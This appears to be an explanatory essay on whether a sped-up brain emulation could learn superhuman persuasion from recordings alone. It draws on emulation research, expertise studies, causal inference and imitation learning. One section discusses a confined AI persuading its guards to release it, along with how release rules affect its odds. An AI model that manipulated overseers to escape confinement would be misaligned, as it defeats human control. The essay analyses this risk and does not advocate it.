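# Could a sped-up brain emulation learn superhuman social skills from books and videos alone?

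## What the thought experiment supposes

A whole brain emulation, or emulation for short, is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as that brain would. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain, but people who argue about catastrophic risk from AI use the idea to ask what a familiar kind of mind could do if it ran much faster than a living one. One such question is whether a sped-up emulation could become better at persuading people than any human by studying books and videos for what it experienced as years, without having a single conversation.

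The scenario seems to have no single founding text, and the people who raise it do not always have the same version in mind. In outline it goes like this:

1. Engineers scan a human brain and build an emulation from the scan.
2. They run the emulation at a high speed-up factor, which is the number of hours it experiences for each hour of clock time. A factor of 1,000 is a convenient round figure.
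3. They give it a library: novels, biographies, psychology textbooks, and recordings of speeches, interviews, negotiations and family quarrels.
4. Until it has finished studying, it talks to nobody.
5. It then meets people, by text, voice or video, with some goal that depends on what they decide to do.

Most of the difficulty is in steps 3 and 4. A trainee car salesman says something, watches the customer's face fall, and tries another line on the next customer. The customer's reaction is contingent feedback, a response from another person that depends on what the learner has just done. A film of a thousand car sales contains many reactions, but none to the viewer. Recorded-only learning is learning from text, audio and video of this kind alone, and the thought experiment is about how far it can go.

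The emulation may rehearse conversations in its head as much as it likes, since nobody can stop it from imagining them. If it also practiced with copies of itself, the scenario would no longer test learning from books and videos alone, because the copies would respond to it.

### Emulation and how far off it is

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt a distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation does so by running the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most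 likely make up an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

The thought experiment needs an emulation in this strict sense because the learner has to learn as a person does. If software only matches a person's outputs, there is no reason to expect that 10,000 hours of reading would change it as they would change the person. Some projects with similar names would not meet this standard. The Stanford team described in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, which would produce a simulation that doesn't represent any particular person.

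Progress towards emulation has come mostly from the fruit fly. In 2024 researchers completed a connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which) for the brain of an adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Another group used the map to build a running model in which each neuron accumulates current, fires at a threshold and resets. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the modellers took the wiring and the number of contacts from the map but assumed the firing thresholds and time constants. They gave every neuron the same values because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

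In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a virtual body that walked, groomed and fed, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The brain-emulation foundation Carboncopies disputed this in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and asked the field to agree on criteria for success before anyone makes such claims. Eon's own technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), had been more modest, describing the fly as "very much a work-in-progress".

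Better evidence came in October from Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They took a map of the 172,433 neurons in one fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the earlier model's parameters without tuning them, and let the network steer a simulated body around obstacles towards smells. It reached 95% of 32 odour sources. This fell to 18% when they shuffled the wiring while preserving how many connections each neuron had, and to 2% when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off, so some of the behaviour does come from the measured wiring. The simulated fly could also learn to avoid an odour it had previously approached, through a rule that weakened one set of synapses when a dopamine signal arrived. To tie the learning to the odour, though, the team had to scale down one class of olfactory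 synapse to 15% of its original strength.

That is a long way from a person who spends years in a library. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models partly by the timescale of the learning they reproduce, from seconds through days to years, and the thought experiment requires years. They also report that most models still leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond and learn. An emulation could get a person's moment-to-moment behaviour right and the rules of learning slightly wrong. It would converse well at first, but nobody could predict how reading several thousand books would change it.

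Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain at the level of synapses. The largest piece of human brain imaged in that detail is about one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Even a complete map would not be enough. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that synapses which look alike can behave differently, and that nobody can yet infer the strength of a connection or the excitability of a cell from structure alone. They propose training a model on tissue that has been both imaged in molecular detail and tested for its electrical responses, but the necessary datasets do not exist.

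Forecasts for brain emulation vary. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts a primate "connectome twin" on a ten-year horizon. One of the 2025 report's authors, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks a human brain on a computer is plausible within the next few decades, but not the next few years. The thought experiment also supposes a 1,000-fold speed-up. Zanichelli and colleagues note that simulating a mammalian brain in real time already strains memory and the links between processors, even with simplified neurons.

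### The arithmetic of study

If the hardware exists, the speed-up gives the emulation more time to study. Its subjective time, the time it experiences, is clock time multiplied by the speed-up factor. At a speed-up of 1,000 times, one clock day contains 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years. The ten thousand hours that popular writing associates with expertise would take ten clock hours. If a book takes six subjective hours to read, the emulation could read 4,000 books in the 24,000 subjective hours of a clock day.

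| Speed-up factor | Subjective time in one clock day | Clock time for 10,000 hours of study | Six-hour books in one clock day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | about 42 days | 40 |
| 100 | 100 days | about 4 days | 400 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 10 hours | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 1 hour | 40,000 |

These figures assume that the emulation studies around the clock. A faithful copy of a human brain would presumably get tired and need sleep, or something that serves the same function. If it studies for eight subjective hours a day, the work takes three times as long. At a speedup of 1,000, the 10,000 hours then take 1,250 subjective days, or 30 clock hours, and the 4,000 books take three clock days. The extra time hardly matters at that speed, but it matters more at a speedup of 10, where 10,000 hours of study would take about four months.

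The emulation can read text at its own pace, but video has to be sped up to match it. If the emulation ran 1,000 times faster than the clock and the engineers played it a film at ordinary speed, each frame of a 24-frames-per-second film would last about 42 subjective seconds. A voice with a pitch of 200 cycles per second would reach it as one wave every five seconds, far too low to hear. The engineers therefore have to play the recording 1,000 times faster, so that an hour of film takes 3.6 seconds of clock time. This requires a faster data feed (a stream of 5 megabits per second becomes one of 5 gigabits) but no other special technology, since the whole recording already exists. Live conversation cannot be sped up this way, because the other person still talks at ordinary speed.

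Speed also helps during conversation. While a person takes one second to finish a sentence, the emulation has nearly 17 minutes to think about its reply. This advantage is separate from having studied, though the two are easy to confuse. A mediocre persuader with 17 minutes to consider each remark may do better than a good one who has to answer at once, so we could infer little from such a success about what the emulation had learned from the library.

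### Versions that change the answer

The most important choice is whose brain the engineers scan, and at what age. An adult emulation begins with a grown person's language and memories, including decades of arguments, apologies, flirtations and job interviews. Strictly speaking, then, it has not learned its social skills from books and videos alone, and the question is how much they can add to the skills it already has. An infant emulation has what evolution supplied and no upbringing. It cannot read the books, and it cannot follow the videos until it has somehow learned a language from them. The question for the infant is whether recordings could produce a normal human mind in the first place, and a confident yes for the adult implies nothing about that.

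Talent matters too, at least if the bar is the best human. Suppose persuasive skill is a single quantity that follows a bell curve. The best of eight billion people would be a little over six standard deviations above the average, and an emulation of a median person would have to cover that whole distance. An emulation of someone who is one in a thousand would start about three standard deviations up, with only half the distance left. Both assumptions are crude, but the direction of the effect seems safe. The people at the top have probably had both unusual gifts and long live practice, so the emulation has to beat that combination by adding only study of books and videos to the talent it starts with. That talent might also be of the wrong sort, since a brilliant student who learns fast from books may not be someone other people warm to.

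The answer also depends on whether engineers may change anything besides the emulation's speed. An unmodified emulation forgets, gets bored and can hold only a few things in mind at once, like the person it was copied from. Engineers could enlarge its memory, remove its fatigue, or run many copies and keep the best one. Each change makes superhuman skill more plausible but makes evidence about human learners less relevant, because no human learner has had those advantages. The unmodified version is the more informative test because it keeps the learner's ability at the human level and varies only the amount of time and the kind of material. An AI system built from scratch would differ from human learners in all three.

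"Superhuman" can mean at least three things here. The weakest is being better than most people, as many salespeople and politicians already are. The next is changing beliefs or actions more than the best human persuaders do, on the same task with the same people. This is what "superhuman persuasion" usually means, and present-day AI may already have achieved it in a narrow area. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, summarises a study of 18,978 conversations in which AI systems reliably out-persuaded expert humans in text. The strongest meaning is being able to get almost anyone to do almost anything.

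An emulation could be more persuasive than any human and still be far from able to persuade almost anyone. If the best human persuader could talk 10 people in 100 into something and the emulation could talk 15 into it, the emulation would be superhuman by a wide margin, but 85 people would still have refused. Persuading almost anyone also depends on how persuadable people are, and there may be requests that most people would refuse whoever made them.

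### Three kinds of social skill

"Social skill" here means the ability to read people and influence them in conversation and relationships to reach a goal. It covers several abilities, and people often have some without the others, as when a good speechwriter is very bad at dinner conversation.

Reading people means working out what someone believes, wants or feels from their words, face and tone. An observer can do this without speaking, and can often check a guess against what the person does next. Producing a persuasive message means finding the words that will change a particular belief or action. Testing this skill requires an audience, but only briefly. An experimenter can ask for people's opinions before and after one conversation, or see whether they give money.

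Managing a relationship over months is harder to define and much harder to test. It includes earning trust, noticing that an ally has gone quiet, repairing an offence, judging when a favour is too large to ask, and telling the same story to several people who will compare notes. Much of it is responding to the effects of one's own earlier conduct. It also depends on the other person's pace, so a friendship that takes three months to build still takes three calendar months, however fast the emulation runs.

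An emulation that learned from recordings might become superb at the first of these and respectable at the second, but it might be no better at the third than the person it was copied from. Whether that would count as superhuman social skill depends on what it was trying to do. It might need little of the third to talk a stranger into a single act in an afternoon, but it would need a great deal to hold a conspiracy together.

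### Why the answer matters for risk

Some scenarios of AI takeover begin with a system that its developers have confined, with no network access and only a few people it can communicate with. It persuades one of them to let it out or to act on its behalf. It succeeds at first contact, before anyone has seen it practise. It would need an ability close to what Bostrom has called a social manipulation superpower. The sped-up emulation illustrates how a system might have gained such an ability, by studying quickly and without communicating with anyone.

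If books and videos are enough, the overseers get no warning. They see a system that has read a great deal and said nothing, and their first evidence of its skill is that it has persuaded somebody to let it out. In that case, they would have reason to restrict its library as well as its conversations. If the skill depends on people's responses to what it says, the emulation has to practise on somebody, and witnesses will see its clumsy early attempts. It might also learn most of the skill from the library and the rest from a few dozen conversations. Overseers who considered those conversations harmless would be giving it the practice it still needed.

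How much skill would be dangerous also depends on how the developers arrange the confinement. Suppose five people guard the emulation that can persuade 15 people in 100, and each decides independently. If any one of them can release it, it has about a 56% chance of persuading at least one. If all five must agree, its chance is below one in ten thousand. Real guards talk to each other, which could raise or lower these chances, so neither number is a forecast. But a confined system might get out even if most people could resist it, and a well-designed release rule might still stop a system with superhuman skill.

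Emulation could make the lack of warning worse. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, KatjaGrace wrote that technology nearly always improves in small steps, but that emulation might be an exception because engineers would be copying a design from nature instead of working one out. Paul Christiano agreed in the same thread that emulation was particularly likely to bring a big jump in capability. He added that growing knowledge of the brain might well speed up AI before anyone had an emulation to run. If the jump happened, overseers would have no weaker emulations to learn from. With an adult emulation, they would at least know whom they had scanned and could ask that person's friends how persuasive he was, but they would not know what several years alone with a library had added.

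## Arguments that speed and study time would be enough

People who expect the emulation to succeed have mostly argued for parts of that conclusion, in different places and often about AI in general. Put together, their case runs like this:

1. The brain produces social skill.
2. An adult emulation already has a working social brain.
3. Skill grows with study.
4. Books and recordings contain what a student of social skill needs.
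5. The best human persuaders are not at the limit of what is possible.
6. So an adult emulation with enough subjective time would become a superhuman persuader.

Hardly anyone who takes emulation seriously disputes the first two statements, and the second follows from what an emulation is. Almost everyone also accepts that study improves skill to some extent. But the argument has to claim that skill keeps growing until it passes the best human. If the emulation instead improved quickly for two subjective years and then levelled off below the best human, the first five statements could all be true, and another thousand years of study would still achieve nothing. Most of the dispute is about whether skill would keep growing, what the recordings contain, and how far social skill can exceed that of the best humans.

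### Charisma as a product of the brain

*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that charisma is part of intelligence. It responds to a common objection to worries about intelligent machines, that charismatic politicians and pop stars run the world and clever people mostly don't. It accepts this observation but denies that it makes intelligence overrated. The book uses "intelligence" to mean whatever separates humans from mice, which includes an orator's skill as much as an engineer's, since charisma also comes from the brain. *intelligence as privilege escalation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this view "standard rationalist doctrine", referring to the community around that forum, and mostly agrees with it.

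The point that social skill comes from the brain rebuts the claim that software could never be charming, but it doesn't explain how the brain acquires the skill. The ability to swim also comes from the brain, yet a person can read about swimming for years and still be unable to swim. The argument also fits a designed AI better than an emulation. A designed AI's mind might be further from a mouse's than ours is, but running a human brain 1,000 times faster doesn't widen that gap.

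*Isn't intelligence overrated?* adds that charismatic behaviour may not be under conscious control. That would make it hard to learn from books and videos. If charismatic people don't know what they do, they can't describe it in their memoirs, and an emulation that worked it out from films of them might still be unable to do it on purpose.

### Speed and indirect reach

*Superintelligence 5*, another post from the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, describes the book's three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The emulation in the thought experiment would be only a speed superintelligence.

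Bostrom thinks that these minds would be good at different tasks, which he calls their direct reach, but that they share the same indirect reach because each could eventually produce the others. The LessWrong essay compares this to somebody who wants to move fast and can either practise sprinting or work for a hedge fund and buy a sports car. Similarly, an emulation with no charm might spend subjective centuries on AI research and build a mind that had plenty. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's post on Bostrom's chapter about cognitive superpowers, mentions that an AI that was strong at AI research might build its own social skills. Bostrom lists social manipulation as one of these superpowers, along with hacking, strategising and amplifying one's own intelligence.

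This is a serious argument about AI risk, but it doesn't support the claim about books and videos. To build a better mind, the emulation would need access to its own software or to a computer it could program, and the engineers have given it only books and videos. If it did become persuasive by rewriting itself, that would show what AI research can do. Bostrom also sets a much higher bar than beating the best human persuader. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

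Speed extends a mind's direct reach most on tasks limited by time. The reading group's example is finding a fact on the internet, which a person running ten times faster would do in a tenth of the time. Reading 4,000 books is a similar task. Speed doesn't remove other limits. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, recounts that Bostrom illustrates quality of intelligence with animals that cannot reach human abilities even when humans train them intensively. A chimpanzee running at 1,000 times normal speed would presumably still lack those abilities. Nobody knows how much of the gap between an average person and the best persuader is a difference in speed, like the gap between slow and fast readers, and how much is a difference in quality, like a much smaller version of the gap between chimpanzees and people.

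### A thousand years to learn

Defenders sometimes challenge doubters to name a skill they could not learn in the equivalent of 1,000 years. The challenge is a good one because most people give up on the violin or Russian after a few hundred hours and don't know what they could do with a few hundred thousand. In one version, the operators may also adjust the learner's brain whenever it gets stuck. Defenders who add this concede that the learner might get stuck, and they are no longer describing an unmodified emulation. They also assume that the operators would know how to extend a brain's abilities, but that science doesn't exist, and copying a brain would not provide it.

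Another reply is that becoming very good is different from becoming extraordinary. People who put 10,000 hours into a field master different approaches to it, and a median person might finish the millennium of study as a very competent persuader of one kind.

Sotala reviews evidence that some people learn faster from the same experiences and keep improving after others have stopped, though he uses it to argue that greater intelligence would help an AI learn. An American study has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people for decades. Within the top 1% of ability, 32% of the highest quarter earned doctorates and 3% got tenure at one of the country's top 50 universities, compared with 20% and 0.4% of the lowest quarter. They all had the same number of hours in a day, so differences in talent probably explain a good part of the gap. But the slower learners might have caught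 up if they'd had 1,000 years, and academic careers are a poor proxy for social skills. I take this as mild evidence that study time can't fully substitute for talent.

Returns to further study may also shrink. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, PhilGoetz estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He attributed the fall to organisation, because a scientific community can absorb only so many results. A physicist in the same thread thought the easy discoveries had already been made, since each experiment he could publish on graphene was much harder than the one before. The physicist's explanation would apply to an emulation studying alone, though PhilGoetz's would not. The tenth book on negotiation repeats much of what is in the first nine, and the four-hundredth may add only one new idea.

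People also disagree about how much anyone learns by reading. Some say they got most of their knowledge from books. They add that the written record includes personal stories as well as textbooks, so a mind that could model the world behind all that text would know a great deal about manipulating people. Others answer that nobody learned what a door or honey is by reading, and that they learn more from a text once they apply it, because words leave out details. The first objection doesn't apply to an emulation of an adult, which would already remember doors, honey and decades of dealing with other people. The second still applies. Someone who reads that open questions put people at ease can try a few at lunch, but the emulation would finish studying thousands of techniques without having practiced any of the new ones.

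### What experts know

Sotala makes the most careful case that study can substitute for live experience. Drawing on the psychologists Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson, he describes expertise as a stock of mental representations that an expert uses to judge what kind of situation this is, which cues matter, what to expect and what to do. In one of Klein's cases, a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot for a small fire and too quiet for a big one. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known was there.

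When experts don't recognise a situation, they fall back on mental simulation, imagining how it arose and what each possible action would do. The emulation's 17 minutes of thought for every second of conversation should be an advantage here. But novices also reason slowly through problems, and they often do badly however careful they are, because they don't know which details to consider. The emulation would have to have already learned the right representations from books and videos.

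On this account, people build representations through practice with feedback. Somebody who repeats a drill with no sign of how it is going may only repeat the same mistakes. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau of professions whose experienced members perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges do well. Of the twelve professions that do badly, nine judge or study people:

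- clinical psychologists, psychiatrists and counsellors
- court judges, parole officers and polygraph examiners
- personnel selectors, student admissions staff and behavioural researchers

There are two possible reasons for this, and they have opposite implications for the emulation. People may be hard to predict, in which case centuries of study would add little. Or these professionals may get poor feedback. A personnel selector seldom finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. If poor feedback is the trouble, the emulation could learn things that the selector did not learn in thirty years on the job, provided its library recorded what happened to people afterwards. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it requires both stable relationships between cues and outcomes and prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

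Sotala argues that such feedback need not come from a live opponent. Serious chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They cover the grandmaster's next move, predict it, then look and try to see what they missed. An AI could do the same with people by predicting the next turn in a recorded conversation, then checking what was actually said. Online video, mailing lists and forums supply an enormous number of conversations. He concludes that the need for interaction would not necessarily hold back an AI's learning very much.

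He acknowledges that chess and Go have exact rules, so a program can simulate them perfectly, while its simulation of people is only as good as its current understanding of them. Recordings are supposed to correct that understanding, but the emulation can check only some of its guesses against them. A chess student who prefers a different move from the grandmaster's can play it out on the board and see whether it loses. If the emulation would have made a different offer from the negotiator on film, it can't see how the other side would have replied. Covering and predicting therefore seems better suited to learning to read people than to learning what to say to them.

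Several of the advantages in Sotala's paper, such as studying many records in parallel or following several streams of attention at once, apply to a designed AI but not to a copied brain. Human mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six steps, and Klein suspected that working memory sets this limit. Sotala points out that giving a simulated brain more computer memory would not enlarge its working memory.

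Still, the emulation could take notes, and patient thinking can achieve a lot within human limits. Sotala's example is the forecasting tournament run by the political scientist Philip Tetlock. Its best participants, the superforecasters, had no special knowledge of most of the questions. They broke each question into possible causes and researched them separately. Tetlock scored forecasts on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. After one year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, and after two years the superforecasters scored 0.07. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100. This is the best evidence in the paper that thinking can replace experience of a subject. But forecasters in a tournament find out which of their predictions came true, and they don't have to persuade anyone to act differently.

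### Room above the best humans

The blogger nostalgebraist could imagine an AI as good at founding a cult as L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but doubted that an AI could go much further and attract people who are normally very reluctant to join cults. Another blogger, Scott Alexander, replied that anyone who sets the limit at the most extreme case yet observed has the burden of proof. Socrates might have supposed that nothing could get colder than an Athenian winter, but physicists needed experiment and theory to find the real limit, absolute zero, which is far lower. Alexander also denied that Hubbard was the human maximum. He ranked Hitler, who had joined a party of 55 members, above Hubbard, and Muhammad above Hitler. He did not accuse Muhammad of manipulation, but considered him a genius at creating movements. Alexander thought the level to worry about was the one above Muhammad.

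Alexander is right that the best performance so far is not a limit. His ranking is weaker evidence, because it is based on what people achieved, which depends on circumstances as well as skill. To separate the two, we would want to see the same person rise repeatedly in different political environments, and famous politicians seldom get the chance. All three men also spent years in front of live audiences, so even if they show how far persuasion can go, they don't show that anyone could get that far by reading.

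A different argument starts with a system that imitates the best human persuaders but also notices every signal, never loses its temper, knows far more, thinks for as long as it likes, and searches through simulated conversations before it speaks. Such a system would very likely be better than the people it imitates. But an unmodified emulation gets only the time, the reading and the imagined conversations, and would still lose its temper as often as the person who was scanned.

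Sceptics answer that noisy domains have low skill ceilings. A few people dominate chess and mathematics, which have clear rules and objective measures of success. Persuasion depends on context and luck, and people resist it, perhaps because they evolved to. On this view, salespeople soon become modestly competent, and after that their results depend mainly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

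However, the amount of noise in a domain doesn't determine how high its skill ceiling is. Noughts and crosses has no noise, yet its ceiling is about the lowest of any game. Kahneman and Klein classed poker and warfare as highly uncertain domains in which the best moves still reliably improve the odds. Noise does make skill slow to acquire. Suppose one sales pitch works on 10% of customers and another on 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual statistical standard, a salesman would need to try each pitch on nearly 700 comparable customers and record the results. Few people do anything like this, so human persuaders have probably missed many improvements of this size. Noise is therefore a reason to expect room to improve on human skill, and to think that pooled records could be a better guide than one person's experience.

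Sotala makes a related point about weather forecasting, which was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had good theory. He expects that individual behaviour could become more predictable in the same way, and cites work in which software judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" alone slightly better than their friends did. There is now more direct evidence that persuasion above the human level is possible in short text conversations, since the AI systems in the study that Clark summarised out-persuaded expert humans. It is much less clear how far above that level an AI or emulation could go, or whether it could do the same in relationships that last for months.

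### More time with the same information

Room for improvement beyond human social skill helps the emulation only if it can find out how to improve. Suppose half of all guards will release the emulation if it appeals to fairness, the other half will if it appeals to pity, and the wrong appeal ends the conversation. If nothing in the library or in a guard's manner distinguishes the two groups, the emulation will succeed half the time, whether it has studied for a day or for 1,000 years. Now suppose the films in the library do contain a cue that indicates the right appeal in four cases out of five, but noticing it takes 20 subjective years of comparison. At a speed-up of 1,000, the emulation finds the cue in about a week of clock time, and its success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Further study of the same films adds nothing. Speed therefore helps the emulation extract what is in the library,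 which may include a great deal that no human has had the patience to extract, but it doesn't provide information the library lacks.

Searching through imagined conversations has the same limitation. Suppose the emulation thinks of 1,000 opening lines and estimates how likely each is to work on a guard. Every line actually has a 10% chance, but the estimates are typically off by five percentage points, following a bell curve. The best-looking line will then appear to have about a 26% chance. If the emulation considers a million lines, the best-looking one will appear to have about a 34% chance. Its real chance will still be 10%, so the extra thought makes the emulation more confident without making it more persuasive.

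The result is better if the lines really do differ. If their true chances vary as much as the errors do, picking the best-looking of 1,000 gives a real chance of about 21%, and picking from a million gives about 27%. So search can help a good deal even with a flawed picture of people, although searching a thousand times as many lines adds only about six percentage points in this example. The errors come from the emulation's picture of people, so removing them requires new evidence about how somebody actually responds rather than another pass over the same estimates.

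The emulation gets evidence about a particular guard once it meets him. It doesn't need to know in advance whether he responds to fairness or to pity if it can ask a harmless question and tell from his answer, which at its speed it has a very long time to consider. The library therefore doesn't have to contain anything about him. But the emulation does have to learn from the library which questions to ask and how to interpret the replies, well enough to do both in its first real conversation.

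## What can be learned in principle from recordings alone

An emulation that practised predicting recorded conversations might learn to tell from the first ten minutes of an hour-long negotiation how the rest would go. But to persuade someone, it has to know how that person would respond to different things it could say, and it can be badly wrong about that even if it predicts recordings very well.

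### Observing and intervening

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this difference a notation. P(sale | flattery) is the share of customers who buy among those a salesman chose to flatter. P(sale | do(flattery)) is the share who would buy if he flattered customers regardless of what they were like. Anyone who watches enough sales can estimate the first. The second concerns an intervention, which Pearl places one level higher in a hierarchy of causal questions. Counterfactuals are at the top, such as whether a customer who heard the flattery and walked out would have bought after a plain pitch.

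Suppose the library holds films of 200 sales conversations, 100 with customers in a warm mood and 100 with customers in a cold one. The salesmen can tell the two moods apart, and they flatter mostly the warm customers.

| | Warm customers who bought | Cold customers who bought | All customers who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 48 of 80 (60%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Plain pitch | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

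The plain pitch does 10 percentage points better than flattery with both warm and cold customers. Flattery still does 20 points better overall, because the salesmen used it mostly on people who were likely to buy anyway. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

A viewer who can see the customers' moods can work out how well each pitch would sell if it were used on everybody. For each pitch, it takes the success rate in each mood and averages the two, weighted by how common each mood is among all customers, here half and half. Flattery would sell to 35% of customers and the plain pitch to 45%. The salesmen in the films used a mixture and sold to 80 of 200, or 40%. So this viewer could outsell them by using the plain pitch on everybody, without ever having spoken to a customer. A viewer who couldn't see the moods would copy the flattery, because it seemed to work better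 in the films, and sell to 35%, less than the salesmen.

A million films would give the second viewer the same 50% and 30%, only more precisely. They would also fit a world without moods, in which flattery really does work on half of all customers and the plain pitch on 30%, and the viewer could not tell that world from the first by watching them. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that data from one level of the hierarchy almost always leave questions at a higher level open, as they do here. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models like these two, which give the same predictions for everything observed so far but different predictions for an intervention, and measures how far one has to go beyond observation to decide between them.

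Knowledge from outside the films can sometimes settle the question. An adult emulation already knows that cheerful people buy more and that salesmen notice who is cheerful, so it would at least doubt the totals. An infant emulation would not doubt them because it lacks that knowledge.

### What the camera catches

To correct for mood, the viewer has to judge it from what the customer did before the pitch, since a smile that follows a compliment may be an effect of the compliment. The judgement also has to be very accurate. Suppose the viewer reads moods correctly four times in five, whichever pitch the salesman went on to use. Flattery still appears to work better, by 57% to 45% among customers it judges warm and by 35% to 23% among those it judges cold. With these numbers, the viewer would have to be right about 94% of the time before the plain pitch appeared to work better. A viewer that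 knew its error rate could allow for it, but to learn that rate it would need some films in which the customer's mood is known for certain.

The emulation could compare thousands of faces frame by frame and might learn to read moods better than the salesmen in the films did. But if a salesman was responding to a limp handshake or a phone call from the week before, the films may not show that cue.

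*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an example in which a human driver watches the road and hears car horns, but the learner has only visual data. The driver scores 1, while the learner scores 0.5 however it uses the images, because they don't capture the horns the driver was responding to.

Imitation can sometimes still work in such cases. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test of whether imitation is feasible when learner and expert see different things, given a diagram of what causes what. It also shows that when the diagram alone can't guarantee success, a learner can sometimes succeed by also using the recorded data on the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates facts that the expert knew from facts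 that nobody in the scene knew, and uses the history of an interaction to recover information about what the expert knew. A salesman who knows from last week's call that a customer is keen probably acts on it from the first minute, and a viewer might work out what he knew from how he opens. But if the customer has just lost her job and told no one, the viewer can't learn that from the salesman's behaviour.

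The emulation could also misread its own conversations. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games, but not given the prize's location in advance, picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because in every game it was trained on, the opened box held the prize.

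In the sales films, 80% of the customers who heard flattery were warm. An emulation that flattered a stranger and then reasoned from the films would think she was 80% likely to be warm, when the real chance is 50%, and would put the chance of a sale at 50%, when it is really 35%. Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat one's own actions as interventions and to learn only from what follows them. This requires knowing what causes what, but it doesn't require practice. An emulation of a careful adult might manage it when it stopped to think, which its speed would allow. It might find it harder to get rid of a feeling, formed over thousands of films, that conversations that sound like this one are going well.

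### Small mistakes in long conversations

Even a viewer who knows which remarks work can end up in a conversation unlike any that has been filmed. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as imitation learning, in which a learner tries to copy an expert's demonstrations without any score of how well it is doing.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If a learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each of T steps is at most 1, then the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The learner makes about Tε mistakes, and after each one it may end up in a situation that no demonstration covered and do badly for up to T more steps.

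With an error rate of 1% and a conversation of 20 turns, T²ε is 4, so in the worst case the learner would have four more bad turns than the expert. At 100 turns the bound reaches 100, which is every turn. In a simpler example that Ross and colleagues cite, where each wrong output becomes the next input, the same error rate would produce about 1.9 mistakes in 20 steps. If mistakes affected only the turn they occurred in, the average over 20 turns would be 0.2.

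Their remedy is an algorithm named DAgger. The learner acts, the expert says what he would have done in each situation the learner got into, and the algorithm adds those answers to the training data and repeats the process. The bound then becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most harm one wrong step can do if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the bound for 20 turns is 0.2, a twentieth of the earlier 4. If one wrong step can ruin everything that follows, u is about 20 and the bound is about 4 again, so the corrections don't lower it. The value of u is probably low for a clumsy joke and high for revealing a secret.

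In DAgger, the expert acts like a coach, showing the trainee what he should have done. In ordinary practice, a trainee can tell from a customer's frown that something went wrong, but not what he should have said. This is poorer feedback than DAgger assumes, so the linear bound may overstate how well ordinary practice works.

The quadratic bound also turned out to be less damaging to pure imitation than it looked. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty disappears under certain conditions:

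- The learner gives a probability to each thing the expert might do next, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what he actually did. Merely counting wrong guesses isn't enough.
- The strategies it can learn include the expert's own.
- It learns one strategy for the whole conversation instead of learning turn 7 separately from turn 8.
- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.

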